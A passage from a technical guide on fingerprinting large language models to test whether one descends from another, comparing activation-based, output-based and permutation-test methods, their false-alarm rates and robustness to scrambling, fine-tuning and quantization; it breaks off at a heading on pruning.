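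## Comparing activations and outputs

An examiner can also run both models on the same inputs and compare their activations and outputs. If a rearranged copy has not been trained further, comparing next-token probabilities on a few prompts will identify it, because they match the source's to several decimal places and those of independent models do not. After fine-tuning, the probabilities no longer match this closely, and the examiner has to judge how much similarity indicates a common origin.

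An investigator can compare two models' outputs or their activations, which are the intermediate values a model computes before producing an output. Reading activations requires white-box access and enough hardware to run both models.

### Hidden states and rotations

Scrambling does change activations. If the scrambler rotates the residual stream by $R$, every hidden state $x$ (the value of the stream after a given layer) becomes $Rx$. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REEF*, get round this by comparing prompts with one another inside each model. Their method runs both models on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly, and stores the hidden states after layer 18 as the rows of a matrix $X$. The table $XX^\top$ then holds the dot product of every pair of prompts, and CKA measures how well the two models' tables agree. A rotation has no effect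 on the table:

$$(XR^\top)(XR^\top)^\top=XR^\top RX^\top=XX^\top$$

Zhang, Liu and colleagues prove this only for permutations and scaling, but Zeng and colleagues prove it for any orthogonal matrix. Changing the RMSNorm gains also makes no difference, as long as the examiner records the stream before normalisation. The table has one row per prompt regardless of the model's width, so the method can compare models of different sizes without aligning anything.

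REEF measured an average similarity of 0.9973 between Llama 2-7B and its derivatives at layer 18, compared with 0.2223 for unrelated models. Llemma, one of the derivatives, scored 0.9962 despite further training on about 700 billion tokens.

### Attention, layer updates and groups of neurons

*AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares how attention shifts in two models when one word of a prompt changes. In one of its 60 pairs of prompts, parallel lines "never" intersect in the first version and "always" intersect in the second. For each attention head, the method subtracts the first prompt's table of attention proportions from the second's and keeps the three largest singular values of the difference. Llama 2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so this gives 3,072 numbers per pair of prompts. CKA then compares the two models' lists across the 60 pairs. The known function-preserving changes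 can reorder the heads but otherwise leave the attention proportions unchanged, and reordering does not affect the CKA score.

TrFP, which Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, follows a prompt through the layers and records how far each layer moves the hidden state. If $h_l$ is the hidden state on entering layer $l$, the method computes

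$$\rho_l=\frac{\|h_{l+1}-h_l\|}{\|h_l\|},\qquad \delta_l=\rho_l-\rho_{l-1},\qquad e_l=\|h_{l+1}-h_0\|$$

One method compares two models using three numbers for each prompt and layer: the relative size of the layer's update, the change in that size since the previous layer, and the distance travelled from the starting point. The method subtracts each number's average over all prompts at each layer, so that only differences between prompts count, and divides each number by its overall spread. It then takes the cosine similarity of the two models' three numbers for each prompt and layer, and averages the results. If the models differ in depth, it pairs layers at the same relative depth.

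Tang and colleagues prove that permutations do not change the three quantities. Their proof uses only the fact that a permutation preserves lengths, so it also covers rotations. Scaling the whole stream changes $e_l$, but dividing by its spread removes the scale.

In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) compare models using a technique from brain imaging. They treat each coordinate of a layer's output as a neuron and use independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals into independent parts, to find 64 groups of neurons in each model that become active together. They average each group's activity at each token and compute the rank correlation between every group in one model and every group in the other. They then average each of these 4,096 correlations over the sample texts and take the highest as the score. They call a correlation above 0.5 strong.

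Tang and colleagues reordered the hidden units, the attention coordinates and the residual stream together in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. The first four rows below give their results. The last row comes from a permutation test by Liu and colleagues on three other models.

| Method | What it compares | Similarity after permutation |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of weights | The weights themselves | 0.094 and 0.043 |
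| REEF | Hidden states at one layer | 0.9998 and 0.9998 |
| AttnDiff | Shifts in attention between paired prompts | 0.9960 and 0.9999 |
| TrFP | Size of each layer's update | 0.9970 and 0.9970 |
| FNF | Activity of groups of neurons | 0.9971 to 0.9986 |

The values in the REEF, AttnDiff and TrFP rows are slightly below 1 because of rounding in 16-bit arithmetic. FNF is the least robust of the four activation methods to other changes, because flipping the signs of some coordinates would alter the average over a group, and a rotation would mix the neurons. Liu and colleagues tested only permutation and scaling.

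### REEF's false alarms

A similarity measure that is unaffected by permutation is of little use if it also gives unrelated models high scores. On the 90 unrelated pairs in the AWM benchmark, Zeng and colleagues found that REEF's mean similarity was 42% for models with about 7 billion parameters and 47% for those with about 13 billion. Many pairs scored above 80%, and some above 95%. REEF still separated ordinary fine-tunes from unrelated models perfectly, but its AUROC for upcycled models was 0.508, about the same as guessing.

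Part of the problem is that ordinary CKA is biased upward when there are few prompts relative to coordinates. For two matrices of independent random numbers with $n$ prompts and $d$ coordinates, the expected score is roughly $d/(d+n)$. With 200 prompts and 8,192 coordinates, Tang and colleagues measured 0.976, as the formula predicts, and 0.001 with the unbiased version.

Even with the bias corrected, REEF does not reliably separate related models from unrelated ones. Tang and colleagues applied it to the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models. The correction lowered the average similarity of unrelated pairs only from 0.718 to 0.646. Related pairs averaged 0.801, but the two groups still overlapped. For example, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B was closer to the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than to its instruction-tuned version (0.674).

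The remaining similarity seems to come largely from training. In a separate test, Tang and colleagues compared the seven base models with copies that had random weights. The average unbiased similarity between models was 0.69 with the trained weights and 0.46 with the random ones. This makes sense because CKA depends on which prompts a model represents similarly, and any competent model will place a question about tax law closer to another tax law question than to one about cooking.

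In their largest test, with 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, Tang and colleagues counted a similarity of 0.5 or more as a match:

| Method | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs rejected | Mean similarity of unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef | 93.9% | 100% | 0.003 |
| REEF | 100% | 0% | 0.728 |
| AttnDiff | 100% | 28.6% | 0.751 |
| TrFP | 100% | 100% | 0.248 |

The fixed threshold makes AttnDiff look worse than it is, because its related pairs averaged 0.988 and a higher threshold would reject more unrelated pairs. TrFP's developers reported its perfect result, and no independent test has confirmed it.

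REEF can also miss real descendants. Liu and colleagues measured a similarity of only 0.32 between Mistral-7B and its descendant SOLAR-10.7B, but 0.91 between ChatGLM2-6B and Llama 3-8B, which are unrelated.

### The case for REEF

The original REEF paper argued that the method can distinguish models with the same architecture but different training data. Its examples were OpenLLaMA and Amber, which both differed clearly from Llama 2-7B. Liu and colleagues later supported this claim, obtaining similarities of 0.42 and 0.37 between these two models and the chat version of Llama 2-7B. The *AttnDiff* paper, which presents a rival method, also reports good results for REEF, with an AUROC of 0.987 on 36 derivatives of Llama 2-7B and 33 unrelated models. At a threshold of 0.5, REEF wrongly flagged none of the unrelated models but missed eight derivatives.

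Most of this favourable evidence uses Llama 2-7B as the reference model, whereas the unfavourable results come from comparing many model families with one another. Llama 2-7B may simply be easier to tell apart from other models.

Even for Llama 2-7B, the published scores are inconsistent. CKA is the cosine of an angle between two tables, so the angle between two models can be no larger than the sum of their angles to a third. Zhang, Liu and colleagues report that FuseLLM-7B, which combines the output distributions of Llama 2-7B, OpenLLaMA and MPT-7B, has a similarity of 0.9996 with Llama 2-7B and 0.62 with MPT-7B. These scores correspond to angles of 1.6 and 51.7 degrees, so Llama 2-7B and MPT-7B can be at most 53.3 degrees apart, and their similarity must be at least 0.59. Yet the paper lists MPT-7B among the unrelated models that score below 0.5 against Llama 2-7B.

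The conflict is larger for AttnDiff. Its scores for FuseLLM-7B are 0.9962 with Llama 2-7B and 0.7851 with MPT-7B. These imply a score of at least 0.72 between Llama 2-7B and MPT-7B, but the reported score is 0.2193. Unless the tests used different prompts or settings, at least one score in each set must be wrong. A true score above 0.7 would agree with the average that Tang and colleagues found for unrelated pairs.

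### Similar behaviour without shared weights

FuseLLM-7B also shows that models can behave alike without shared ancestry. Its weights have a cosine similarity of 0.9997 with those of Llama 2-7B, 0.0194 with those of OpenLLaMA and zero with those of MPT-7B. Its developers evidently started from Llama 2-7B and used the other two as teachers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues nevertheless treat REEF's scores of 0.67 for OpenLLaMA and 0.62 for MPT-7B as successes, because they count all three models as sources. An examiner who did the same in a dispute would wrongly accuse the developer of copying weights from OpenLLaMA and MPT-7B. The scores are weak evidence even of distillation, since both are below the average of 0.728 for unrelated pairs in Tang and colleagues' test.

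The clearest test of a fingerprint is a distilled student that started from fresh random weights. Thakur and Khoury's weight-based score passed this test with six small students. Tests of activation methods have mostly used students that did not start from fresh weights. AttnDiff gave a similarity of 0.9873 to a "distilled" Qwen2.5-7B, but that model started from the reference model's own weights, so the high score was correct. This result does not show how AttnDiff would score a student that copied only behaviour.

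Methods that compare only outputs would mistake a distilled student for a copy of its teacher if the student reproduced the teacher's outputs perfectly. Real students are imperfect, but better distillation makes this mistake more likely.

Researchers also disagree about what a fingerprint should detect. Liu and colleagues count models of different sizes from the same series as related, and regard FNF's score of 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B as a success. Tang and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B as unrelated, which is right if descent means inherited weights. FNF scored Mistral-7B and its descendant SOLAR-10.7B at 0.57, barely higher than the Qwen pair, so an examiner could not use the score to distinguish descent from membership in the same series.

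### When the examiner can only send queries

If a developer offers the suspect model only as a service and will not hand over the weights, the examiner can only run a black-box test. Many services return only text, but some return a probability for every possible next token. The *AttnDiff* paper includes a small trial of a fingerprint computed from these probabilities. It scored 0.82 for one related model and 0.58 for one unrelated model, which is too little data to set a threshold.

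Two related models may word the same answer differently, which makes free text hard to compare. In *Stemma* (July 2026), Zhang, Safronov and Martin avoid this by asking multiple-choice questions. They call the set of questions to which a model gives the same option a decision region, and test whether the suspect model has inherited the reference model's regions.

The examiner first asks the reference model 3,000 questions from MMLU, each four times with the options in a different order. A question is useful if the reference model keeps choosing the same wrong answer and prefers it by a clear margin, while an unrelated third model rarely chooses it. Right answers reveal little because all good models tend to give them. The examiner then asks the suspect model the best 40 questions, again with the options in four different orders. The score is the share of the 160 replies that repeat the reference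 model's mistake.

In an illustration with Qwen2.5-7B as the reference model, its instruction-tuned version made the same choice as the reference on 39 of the 40 selected questions, and the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B did so on 10. On 40 random questions, the counts were 32 and 21.

Across 770 pairs drawn from 56 models, Stemma had an AUROC of 0.967. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs (about six), it found 86 of the 98 derivations (87.8%). The best of four earlier black-box methods had an AUROC of 0.665, mainly because those methods performed poorly when the examiner queried the reference model with plain text and the suspect model through a chat format. When both received plain text, an earlier method that compares next-token predictions reached 0.988, slightly ahead of Stemma's 0.965, although Stemma found more derivatives at the 1% threshold. Stemma is therefore most useful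 for testing a real service, where the provider may add a system prompt or retrieved documents. Its AUROC was 0.995 in tests with such additions.

A distilled model may learn its teacher's mistakes, and the benchmark does not measure how often this would cause a false match. It includes distilled models, such as a Mistral-7B trained on answers from a DeepSeek-R1 model, but groups them with the model that supplied their weights, and no DeepSeek model is among the references. Zhang, Safronov and Martin also assume that the provider does not detect the test questions or change its answers to them. They warn against relying on a score alone to attribute a model or take action against its developer.

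### Choosing between weights, activations and outputs

An examiner who has both sets of weights should start with them. Weights give direct evidence about descent, and some weight tests, such as matching the rows of the gate and up matrices, produce a p-value. Activations are the next choice if the models differ so much in shape that the weights are hard to align, or if the examiner wants to narrow a long list of possible ancestors. TrFP has the best published record for this purpose. The examiner should keep the prompts secret, because a developer who knows them can train the model to lower its AttnDiff or TrFP score.

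A match in outputs alone is a reason to ask for the weights. If the examiner obtains them and the two kinds of evidence disagree, the pattern suggests what to check next:

| Weights | Activations or outputs | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Differ | Heavy retraining, or a model that inherited only some layers |
| No match | Similar | Distillation, similar training data, or scrambling that the weight test cannot handle |
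| No match | Outputs identical apart from rounding | Almost certainly a scrambled copy, so repeat the weight comparison after folding the gains and undoing any rotation |

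## Turning a similarity score into evidence of descent

A similarity score is evidence of descent only if unrelated models seldom score as high, which examiners can't tell from the score alone. A score of 0.336 is far higher than any Thakur and Khoury found when they used their signature to compare unrelated models, but Zeng and colleagues found that REEF gave unrelated pairs an average score above 0.4. Examiners can put scores from different methods on one scale by converting them to p-values, which give the probability that two unrelated models would match at least as closely. An examiner who calls two models related when the p-value is 0.01 or less will wrongly flag about 1% of unrelated pairs.

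Zhu and colleagues (ICML 2025) developed two kinds of test for turning a similarity score into evidence of descent. Their order test gives p-values that are mathematically proven to be valid, but it misses a derivative if someone has rearranged the weights. Their robust test still works after rearrangement, but only experiments support its error rate.

### The null hypothesis

A statistical test starts from an assumption that the evidence might contradict, called the null hypothesis. Here the assumption is that the reference model's weights $\theta_1$ and the suspect model's weights $\theta_2$ are statistically independent:

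$$H_0:\theta_1\perp\theta_2$$

Zhu and colleagues treat only the starting weights as random. They treat the training data, its order and every other choice by the developer as part of a fixed procedure that turns those weights into a finished model.

A student distilled into fresh weights depends on its teacher only through the teacher's outputs. Those outputs would be the same for any order of the teacher's hidden units, and the order test uses only that order. Distillation therefore does not cause false matches in this test.

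### Why shuffled copies give an exact p-value

Before training, the hidden units of an MLP layer are interchangeable. The developer draws the weights of every unit from the same distribution, so all orders of the units are equally likely. The usual training algorithms, such as Adam, then update each unit by a rule that ignores its position. If the developer had shuffled the units before training, the result would have been the same finished model with its units shuffled. For a training procedure $A$, starting weights $\theta^0$ and a permutation $\pi$ of the hidden units,

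$$A(\pi(\theta^0))=\pi(A(\theta^0))$$

The developer was therefore just as likely to produce any given shuffled copy of the finished reference model as the original. The examiner can make such copies without any training. The original and its copies are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, but they are not independent, because they all contain the same units.

The examiner computes the similarity $s_0$ between the reference and the suspect, then shuffles the reference $T$ times and computes the similarities $s_1,\dots,s_T$ between the copies and the suspect. The p-value is

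$$p=\frac{1+\#\{t:s_t\ge s_0\}}{T+1}$$

A derivative normally keeps its parent's hidden units in their original positions, so it matches the parent better than it matches shuffled copies of the parent. If the suspect is independent, the original order is no more likely than any shuffled order to match it best. For example, if 39 of 99 shuffled copies match the suspect at least as well as the original does, the p-value is 0.40.

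With 99 copies and no ties, an independent suspect is equally likely to produce any of the values 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The p-value is exact in this sense: the chance of getting 0.01 is 1%, whatever the training data and whatever similarity measure the examiner chose. A poor measure makes the test miss more derivatives but does not make it flag more unrelated models. (The algorithm as printed in the paper returns values one step lower, from 0 to 0.99. With a threshold of 0.01 it would flag 2% of independent suspects, so an examiner should use the formula above, which agrees with the paper's theorem.)

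The proof makes assumptions only about the reference model, so a developer who tests other people's models against their own can rely on the false-alarm rate without trusting whoever made the suspect model. The assumptions would fail if the reference model's developer had given each hidden unit a learning rate that depended on its position. Zhu and colleagues also prove a slightly more general version of the theorem to cover dropout, which switches off random units during training.

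### A formula in place of repeated shuffling

With $T$ shuffled copies, the p-value cannot fall below $1/(T+1)$, which is 0.01 for 99 copies. Reaching one in a million would take 999,999 copies, and the examiner would have to compare billions of weights again for each one.

Zhu and colleagues avoid this by matching hidden units. They compute the cosine similarity between every row of the up matrix $U$ in one model and every row of $U$ in the other, and find the one-to-one matching $\pi$ with the highest total. They then measure how closely the matching follows the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

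$$r=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}(\pi(i)-i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

Suppose a layer has four hidden units, and the best matching assigns units 1, 2, 3 and 4 to units 2, 1, 3 and 4. The squared differences between the paired unit numbers sum to 2, so the correlation $r$ is 0.8. This is weak evidence, because 4 of the 24 possible matchings have a correlation of 0.8 or more. But in a layer with 11,008 units, as in Llama 2-7B, even a correlation of 0.05 or more would occur by chance only about once in 13 million times.

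For independent models, the best matching is equally likely to be any permutation. The distribution of $r$ is then the same for every pair of models, so the examiner can look up the p-value without making any copies. The test converts $r$ to

$$t=r\sqrt{\frac{h-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and finds the probability of a value this large in Student's t-distribution with $h-2$ degrees of freedom.

Each layer gives its own p-value. Shuffling the units of one layer does not affect the matching in another, so these p-values are independent under the null hypothesis. Fisher's method combines them into the sum $-2\sum_\ell\ln p_\ell$, which for $L$ layers follows a chi-squared distribution with $2L$ degrees of freedom. Weak evidence from many layers can add up to strong evidence. If each of 32 layers had a p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value would be about 1 in 60 million.

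Another version matches the units' activations instead of the rows of $U$. Zhu and colleagues computed the activations by running both models on sequences of random tokens, but the proof holds for any inputs.

### Results on 21 models

Zhu and colleagues applied the order test to 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture. These form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related. All three versions of the test identified every related pair. The table shows some of the comparisons with Llama 2-7B.

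| Suspect model | Related to Llama 2-7B? | Weight distance, 99 shuffles | Matched rows of $U$ | Matched activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B (first version) | no | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.1 | no | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Amber | no | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | no | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | yes | 0.01 | below $10^{-307}$ | below $10^{-307}$ |
| CodeLlama-7B | yes | 0.01 | below $10^{-307}$ | below $10^{-307}$ |
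| Llemma-7B | yes | 0.01 | below $10^{-307}$ | below $10^{-307}$ |

Values below $10^{-307}$ are too small for ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The matching version also gave a value this small for Miqu and Llama 2-70B, but 0.571 for Llama 3.1-70B and 0.539 for another unrelated model of that size.

Zhu and colleagues found every related pair of models by calibrating the distance between their weights. Earlier researchers had rejected this distance as a sign of ancestry because some related models lie farther apart than some unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that comparing each distance with those of shuffled copies puts the distances on a standard scale.

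Shuffling cannot calibrate a comparison of outputs in this way, because a shuffled copy has the same outputs as the original. Without calibration, the divergence between next-token probabilities was misleading, since by that measure CodeLlama was farther from its ancestor, Llama 2-7B, than two unrelated models, the first Llama and Amber, were.

### Comparing two matchings

The order test relies on the suspect's hidden units keeping their original positions. If someone shuffles them after training, the best matching follows the shuffled order, which is unrelated to the reference's. When Zhu and colleagues scrambled Llama 2-7B itself, the order test gave p-values of 0.517 for the rows of $U$ and 0.323 for the activations. The proof still holds, since it only covers false alarms. A high p-value from the order test therefore does not show that two models are independent.

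The robust test relies on the pairing of rows in the gate matrix $G$ and the up matrix $U$. Row $i$ of each belongs to the same hidden unit, so a scrambler who moves one must move the other to the same place. The examiner matches the two models' units once by their gate activations and once by their up-projection activations, then computes the Spearman correlation between the two matchings.

If the scrambler reorders a layer's three units so that the correct matching is 3, 1, 2, the order test compares this with 1, 2, 3 and gets a correlation of −0.5. The robust test compares the matching from the gate activations with the matching from the up-projection activations. Both are 3, 1, 2, so the correlation is 1.

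Zhu and colleagues compare activations instead of weights because the effects of rotating the residual stream and changing the RMSNorm gains cancel out in the activations, so the examiner doesn't have to estimate the rotation. This helps because when they tried to undo rotations by least squares, the fitted rotation also aligned independent models.

The test also works on models with a plain MLP, such as GPT-2, if the examiner first trains a small gated MLP to imitate the plain one in each model and then compares the two imitations. In the first layer, this gave a p-value of about $10^{-63}$ for GPT-2 and its descendant distilgpt2, and 0.359 for GPT-2 and the first GPT model, which is independent of it.

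### How far to trust the robust test

The robust test returned p-values at or below the limit of floating-point arithmetic for all 69 related pairs and for the scrambled copies. On the 141 independent pairs, its p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values should be. About seven of these independent pairs should fall below 0.05 by chance; the first Llama, for example, got 0.049 against Llama 2-7B. A threshold of 0.05 is therefore much too lenient for an accusation.

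This evidence is weaker than proof. Shuffling the reference model's units cannot provide proof, because it changes both matchings in the same way and so doesn't change how well they agree. Zhu and colleagues list exact p-values for this setting as an open problem. The 141 pairs also come from only 21 models, many of them fine-tunes of the same few originals, so they provide much less information than 141 independent pairs would.

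The test could fail if independent models learned similar hidden units. Suppose that both models had a unit for recognising dates. The two units might have similar gate activations and similar up-projection activations, and both matchings would then pair them even though neither model descends from the other. If just 2% of the units in each of 32 layers agreed in this way, the combined value would typically fall below $10^{-20}$. The even spread across the 141 pairs suggests that this does not happen in those models.

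Models trained on the same data are the most likely to learn similar units. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues compared their two models that differ only in starting weights and data order, both with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo architecture, at four points during training:

| Training tokens | Order test, rows of $U$ | Order test, activations | Robust test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.641 | 0.119 | 0.809 |
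| 1 billion | 0.789 | 0.483 | 0.443 |
| 10 billion | 0.707 | 0.277 | 0.343 |
| 18 billion | 0.819 | 0.141 | 0.027 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the tests raise no false alarms even for such similar models. That is a fair reading, but the robust values fall at every step. Four independent random numbers would do so one time in 24, so this may well be chance. It could also be the start of a trend, and 18 billion tokens is less than 1% of the number used to train Llama 2. A longer run of the same experiment would show which it is.

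### Reversed signs

The published robust test has a weakness that does not show up in its experiments. It matches units by signed cosine similarity, so two exactly opposite rows of activations get the lowest possible score. In a gated MLP, a scrambler can reverse the sign of any row of $U$ and compensate in $D$. This does not affect the gate matching, but it makes the up-projection matching pair every reversed unit with the wrong partner.

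Reversing a random half of the units would not hide a copy. The other half would still match correctly, giving a correlation of about 0.5 between the matchings, which is far higher than chance would produce with 11,008 units. Reversing all of them would probably hide it, because no unit would then match its correct partner by up-projection activations and the correlation would be close to zero.

Zhu and colleagues say their test is robust to six kinds of change, one of which multiplies a layer's MLP matrices by any non-zero constant. This claim is too broad for the algorithm as written, because the constant could be −1. They do not report which constants they used. An examiner can correct this weakness by matching the up-projection activations on the absolute value of the cosine. The gate activations do not need this correction, because a scrambler cannot reverse their signs in a model with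 SiLU. The weakness and the correction both follow from the algebra, and an examiner should test the corrected version on independent models before relying on it.

### Using other models to estimate the error rate

Most fingerprints have no built-in null distribution. Their developers estimate one from the scores of models known to be unrelated. Thakur and Khoury use a conformal p-value, which ranks the suspect among $n$ such models. If $k$ of them score at least as high against the reference as the suspect does,

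$$p=\frac{k+1}{n+1}$$

The formula is the same as for shuffled copies, but a short program can shuffle a model 99 times, while 99 independent models require 99 separate pretraining runs. Thakur and Khoury had seven independent models with the same dimensions as Llama 2-7B, so their p-value cannot be lower than 1/8. CodeLlama's score was about 800 times the highest of the seven, yet its conformal p-value is still 1/8 because the formula uses only the ranking of the scores.

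Even 1/8 assumes that the seven models are exchangeable with an unrelated suspect. They include two versions of OpenLLaMA and two of Baichuan, and models by the same developer may resemble each other more than they resemble other developers' models. Thakur and Khoury warn that sample size should be measured by the number of independently trained originals. One of their benchmarks has 84 unrelated pairs but only three reference models, and they put its effective sample size at three.

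The same problem affects the AWM benchmark, because its 90 unrelated pairs come from only 20 models. Zeng and colleagues report Z-scores of about 355 for many derived pairs, which puts them 355 standard deviations from the unrelated average. Ninety pairs are too few to show how unrelated scores are distributed that far out. Under a normal distribution, the probability of such a value would be less than $10^{-27000}$, but the unrelated scores do not appear to be normally distributed. The highest is about four standard deviations above the average, which would happen less than 1% of the time in 90 normal draws.

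For any distribution with a known mean and standard deviation, Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of scores that lie $Z$ or more standard deviations from the mean to at most $1/Z^2$. That limit is about 1 in 126,000 for a Z-score of 355, but only 1 in 147 for the heavily pruned Llama 3.2-1B, which has a Z-score of 12.14. Even these limits are too optimistic, because Zeng and colleagues had to estimate the mean and standard deviation from the same 20 models. The scores separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly, but even with 90 fully independent pairs, finding no false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3.3% at the 95% confidence level.

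An examiner can get more comparison models by using untrained ones. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes a lineage test that correlates two models' outputs on random inputs. Its null distribution comes from about 2,500 pairs of untrained models with different random weights, each evaluated on 10,000 inputs, and closely matches a normal distribution centred on zero. These models are certainly independent, but the examiner needs to know how independent models score after training. Training makes unrelated models more alike by some measures, including REEF's, so a threshold set using untrained models could be too low. The examiner should check the threshold on trained models before using it.

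A mathematical model of the null distribution can replace the comparison models. Zhang and Goldstein calculate their tiny p-values this way, but the p-values are only as reliable as the assumption that the rotation fitted between independent models is uniformly random.

Comparison models can also turn out to be related. The "weight-seed" versions of Pythia-160M, a research model, were meant to start from different random weights than the original. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) examined the 50 groups of weights that are random at the start. In the first saved checkpoint, their distance from Pythia-160M's was about $\sqrt2$ times their own size, as expected for independent random weights. One training step later, they were identical to Pythia-160M's.

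The final models descend from these copied weights. The embeddings of tokens too rare to appear in training differ from those copied at step 1 only by a scaling factor, because the weights gradually shrink during training. An examiner who counted such a pair as unrelated would set the threshold too high and miss real derivatives.

### Screening many suspects

An error rate that seems low for one comparison can produce many false accusations in a search across many models. Suppose an examiner tests 1,000 unrelated models against one reference and flags every model with a p-value of 0.01 or less. About ten will be flagged by chance. If the collection also contains ten real derivatives and the test detects them all, about half of the roughly 20 flagged models will be unrelated to the reference. A p-value of 0.01 therefore does not mean that a flagged model is 99% likely to be a derivative.

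The remedy is to set a stricter threshold by dividing 0.01 by the number of comparisons. For 1,000 suspects, the threshold becomes 0.00001, which keeps the chance of even one false accusation at or below 1%. For the roughly 2.9 million public models on the Hub, it would be about $3\times10^{-9}$. Zhu and colleagues note that exact p-values let the examiner control the false-positive rate through the threshold. The matching version of the order test can easily reach these levels, but a version that uses 99 shuffles cannot. A conformal test would need at least 99,999 independent models to search 1,000 suspects. Only seven are available for Llama 2-7B, and flagging every suspect that scored above all seven could produce about 125 false accusations among the 1,000.

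The examiner has to count every comparison, including those within a single pair of models. Zhu and colleagues compared each of 32 layers with each of 28 to find out which layers a pruned Llama model had kept, making 896 comparisons at a threshold of 0.0001. If the robust test's values behave like p-values, this would produce about 0.09 false matches on average. An examiner who runs several tests on the same suspect and reports only the lowest p-value also needs a stricter threshold.

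False matches tend to come in groups. If an unrelated model happens to match the reference, its fine-tunes will probably match too, because they inherit its weights. Ten flagged models from one family are therefore not ten separate pieces of evidence.

When the p-value is below $10^{-307}$, a wrong conclusion about descent is far more likely to come from a mislabelled file, a programming error or a mistaken belief about the reference model's history than from chance. The examiner can reduce these risks by downloading both models again, checking their file hashes and running the same code on pairs whose relationship is known.

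## Further training, pruning and deliberate evasion

Rearranging a model's weights still leaves every number traceable to its source. Further training replaces those numbers and pruning deletes them, so both can erase the evidence that a fingerprint depends on. Most developers who train or prune an existing model are not trying to hide its origin, but they can change its weights more than someone who deliberately scrambles them.

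The AWM benchmark of Zeng and colleagues provides the widest comparison. The table gives the range of Z-scores (distances from the average for unrelated models, in standard deviations) for the ten derived models of each kind.

| Change | AWM | HuRef | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 343 to 355 | 43 to 45 | 1.9 to 2.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 355 | 45 | 1.2 to 2.0 |
| Extension to images or sound | 290 to 355 | 22 to 44 | 0.1 to 0.8 |
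| Continued pretraining | 135 to 269 | 0.3 to 40 | 0.3 to 1.9 |
| Upcycling to a mixture of experts | 150 to 332 | 4 to 43 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Pruning | 12 to 344 | 0.3 to 28 | 0.5 to 1.8 |

The maximum score differs between columns. An identical copy would score about 355 with AWM and 45 with HuRef, but only about 2 with REEF, because REEF's scores for unrelated models vary widely. At a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, HuRef detected every model made by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or extension to other media. It detected nine of the ten upcycled models, eight of the ten pruned ones and only five of the ten that had undergone continued pretraining.

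### From fine-tuning to continued pretraining

Tang and colleagues compared Llama 2-7B with six models that other developers had trained further on very different amounts of text:

| Derivative | Further training (tokens) | Cosine similarity of weights | HuRef | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance-7B | 5 million | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.9996 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 370 million | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.9998 |
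| WizardMath-7B | 1.8 billion | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | 13 billion | 0.928 | 0.463 | 0.9995 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 500 billion | 0.533 | 0.018 | 0.9993 |
| Llemma-7B | 700 billion | 0.508 | 0.016 | 0.9995 |

Light fine-tuning barely changes the weights. Even after further training on 700 billion tokens, more than a third of the number Llama 2 was originally trained on, the weights have a cosine similarity of 0.508 with the original, while unrelated pairs in a separate test averaged 0.034. A direct comparison of weights therefore still works after this much training if nobody has rearranged the suspect model's weights.

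HuRef loses much more because it multiplies several altered matrices together. Suppose training adds a random change to each matrix, so that its cosine similarity to the original is $c$. The product of two such matrices then has a similarity of about $c^2$, and the product of four has about $c^4$. For CodeLlama, $c$ is 0.533, so a product of two matrices should score about 0.28. Thakur and Khoury measured 0.336 with their centred signature, which uses a product of two, and this was their lowest score for a public derivative. HuRef uses products of four matrices, so it should score about 0.08. Its measured score is even lower, so assuming random changes gives only a rough estimate.

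Qwen2.5-Coder had the longest continued pretraining in the AWM benchmark. Its developers started from Qwen2.5-7B and trained it on another 5.5 trillion tokens. AWM's Z-score was 135, which implies a similarity of about 38%, compared with at most 1.5% for unrelated models. HuRef's Z-score was 0.57, too low to distinguish Qwen2.5-Coder from an unrelated model. HuRef did even worse on Qwen2.5-Math, with a Z-score of 0.28 after 1 trillion tokens of continued pretraining.

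The number of tokens is only a rough measure of how far the weights have moved. Llemma and Qwen2-Math each had about 700 billion tokens of further training, but AWM gave them Z-scores of 250 and 183. HuRef's scores vary more, with 39.5 for a Gemma-7B model trained on 500 billion tokens of code and 3.4 for a Llama 2-70B model trained on 520 billion. The learning rate probably matters as much as the amount of text, but the benchmark does not separate their effects.

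Activations change less than weights. TrFP, AttnDiff and REEF all gave similarities above 0.98 for CodeLlama and Llemma. Much of AttnDiff's durability comes from comparing pairs of prompts. When Zhang and colleagues used ordinary attention maps instead of the difference between the maps for two prompts, similarity fell to 0.51 for CodeLlama and 0.29 for Llemma. However, AttnDiff and REEF also gave many unrelated models high scores, so a high score from either is weak evidence of descent on its own.

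Quantization changes each weight only slightly, and most methods tolerate it. TrFP's lowest score for a quantized model was 0.83, for Qwen3-1.7B. HuRef gave quantized copies of Falcon3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B similarities of at least 0.98 but gave a quantized copy of OLMo-2-7B only 0.007. Tang and colleagues do not explain the low score, but a fault in the comparison seems more likely than a real loss of similarity, because quantization does not change weights that much.

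### Pruning

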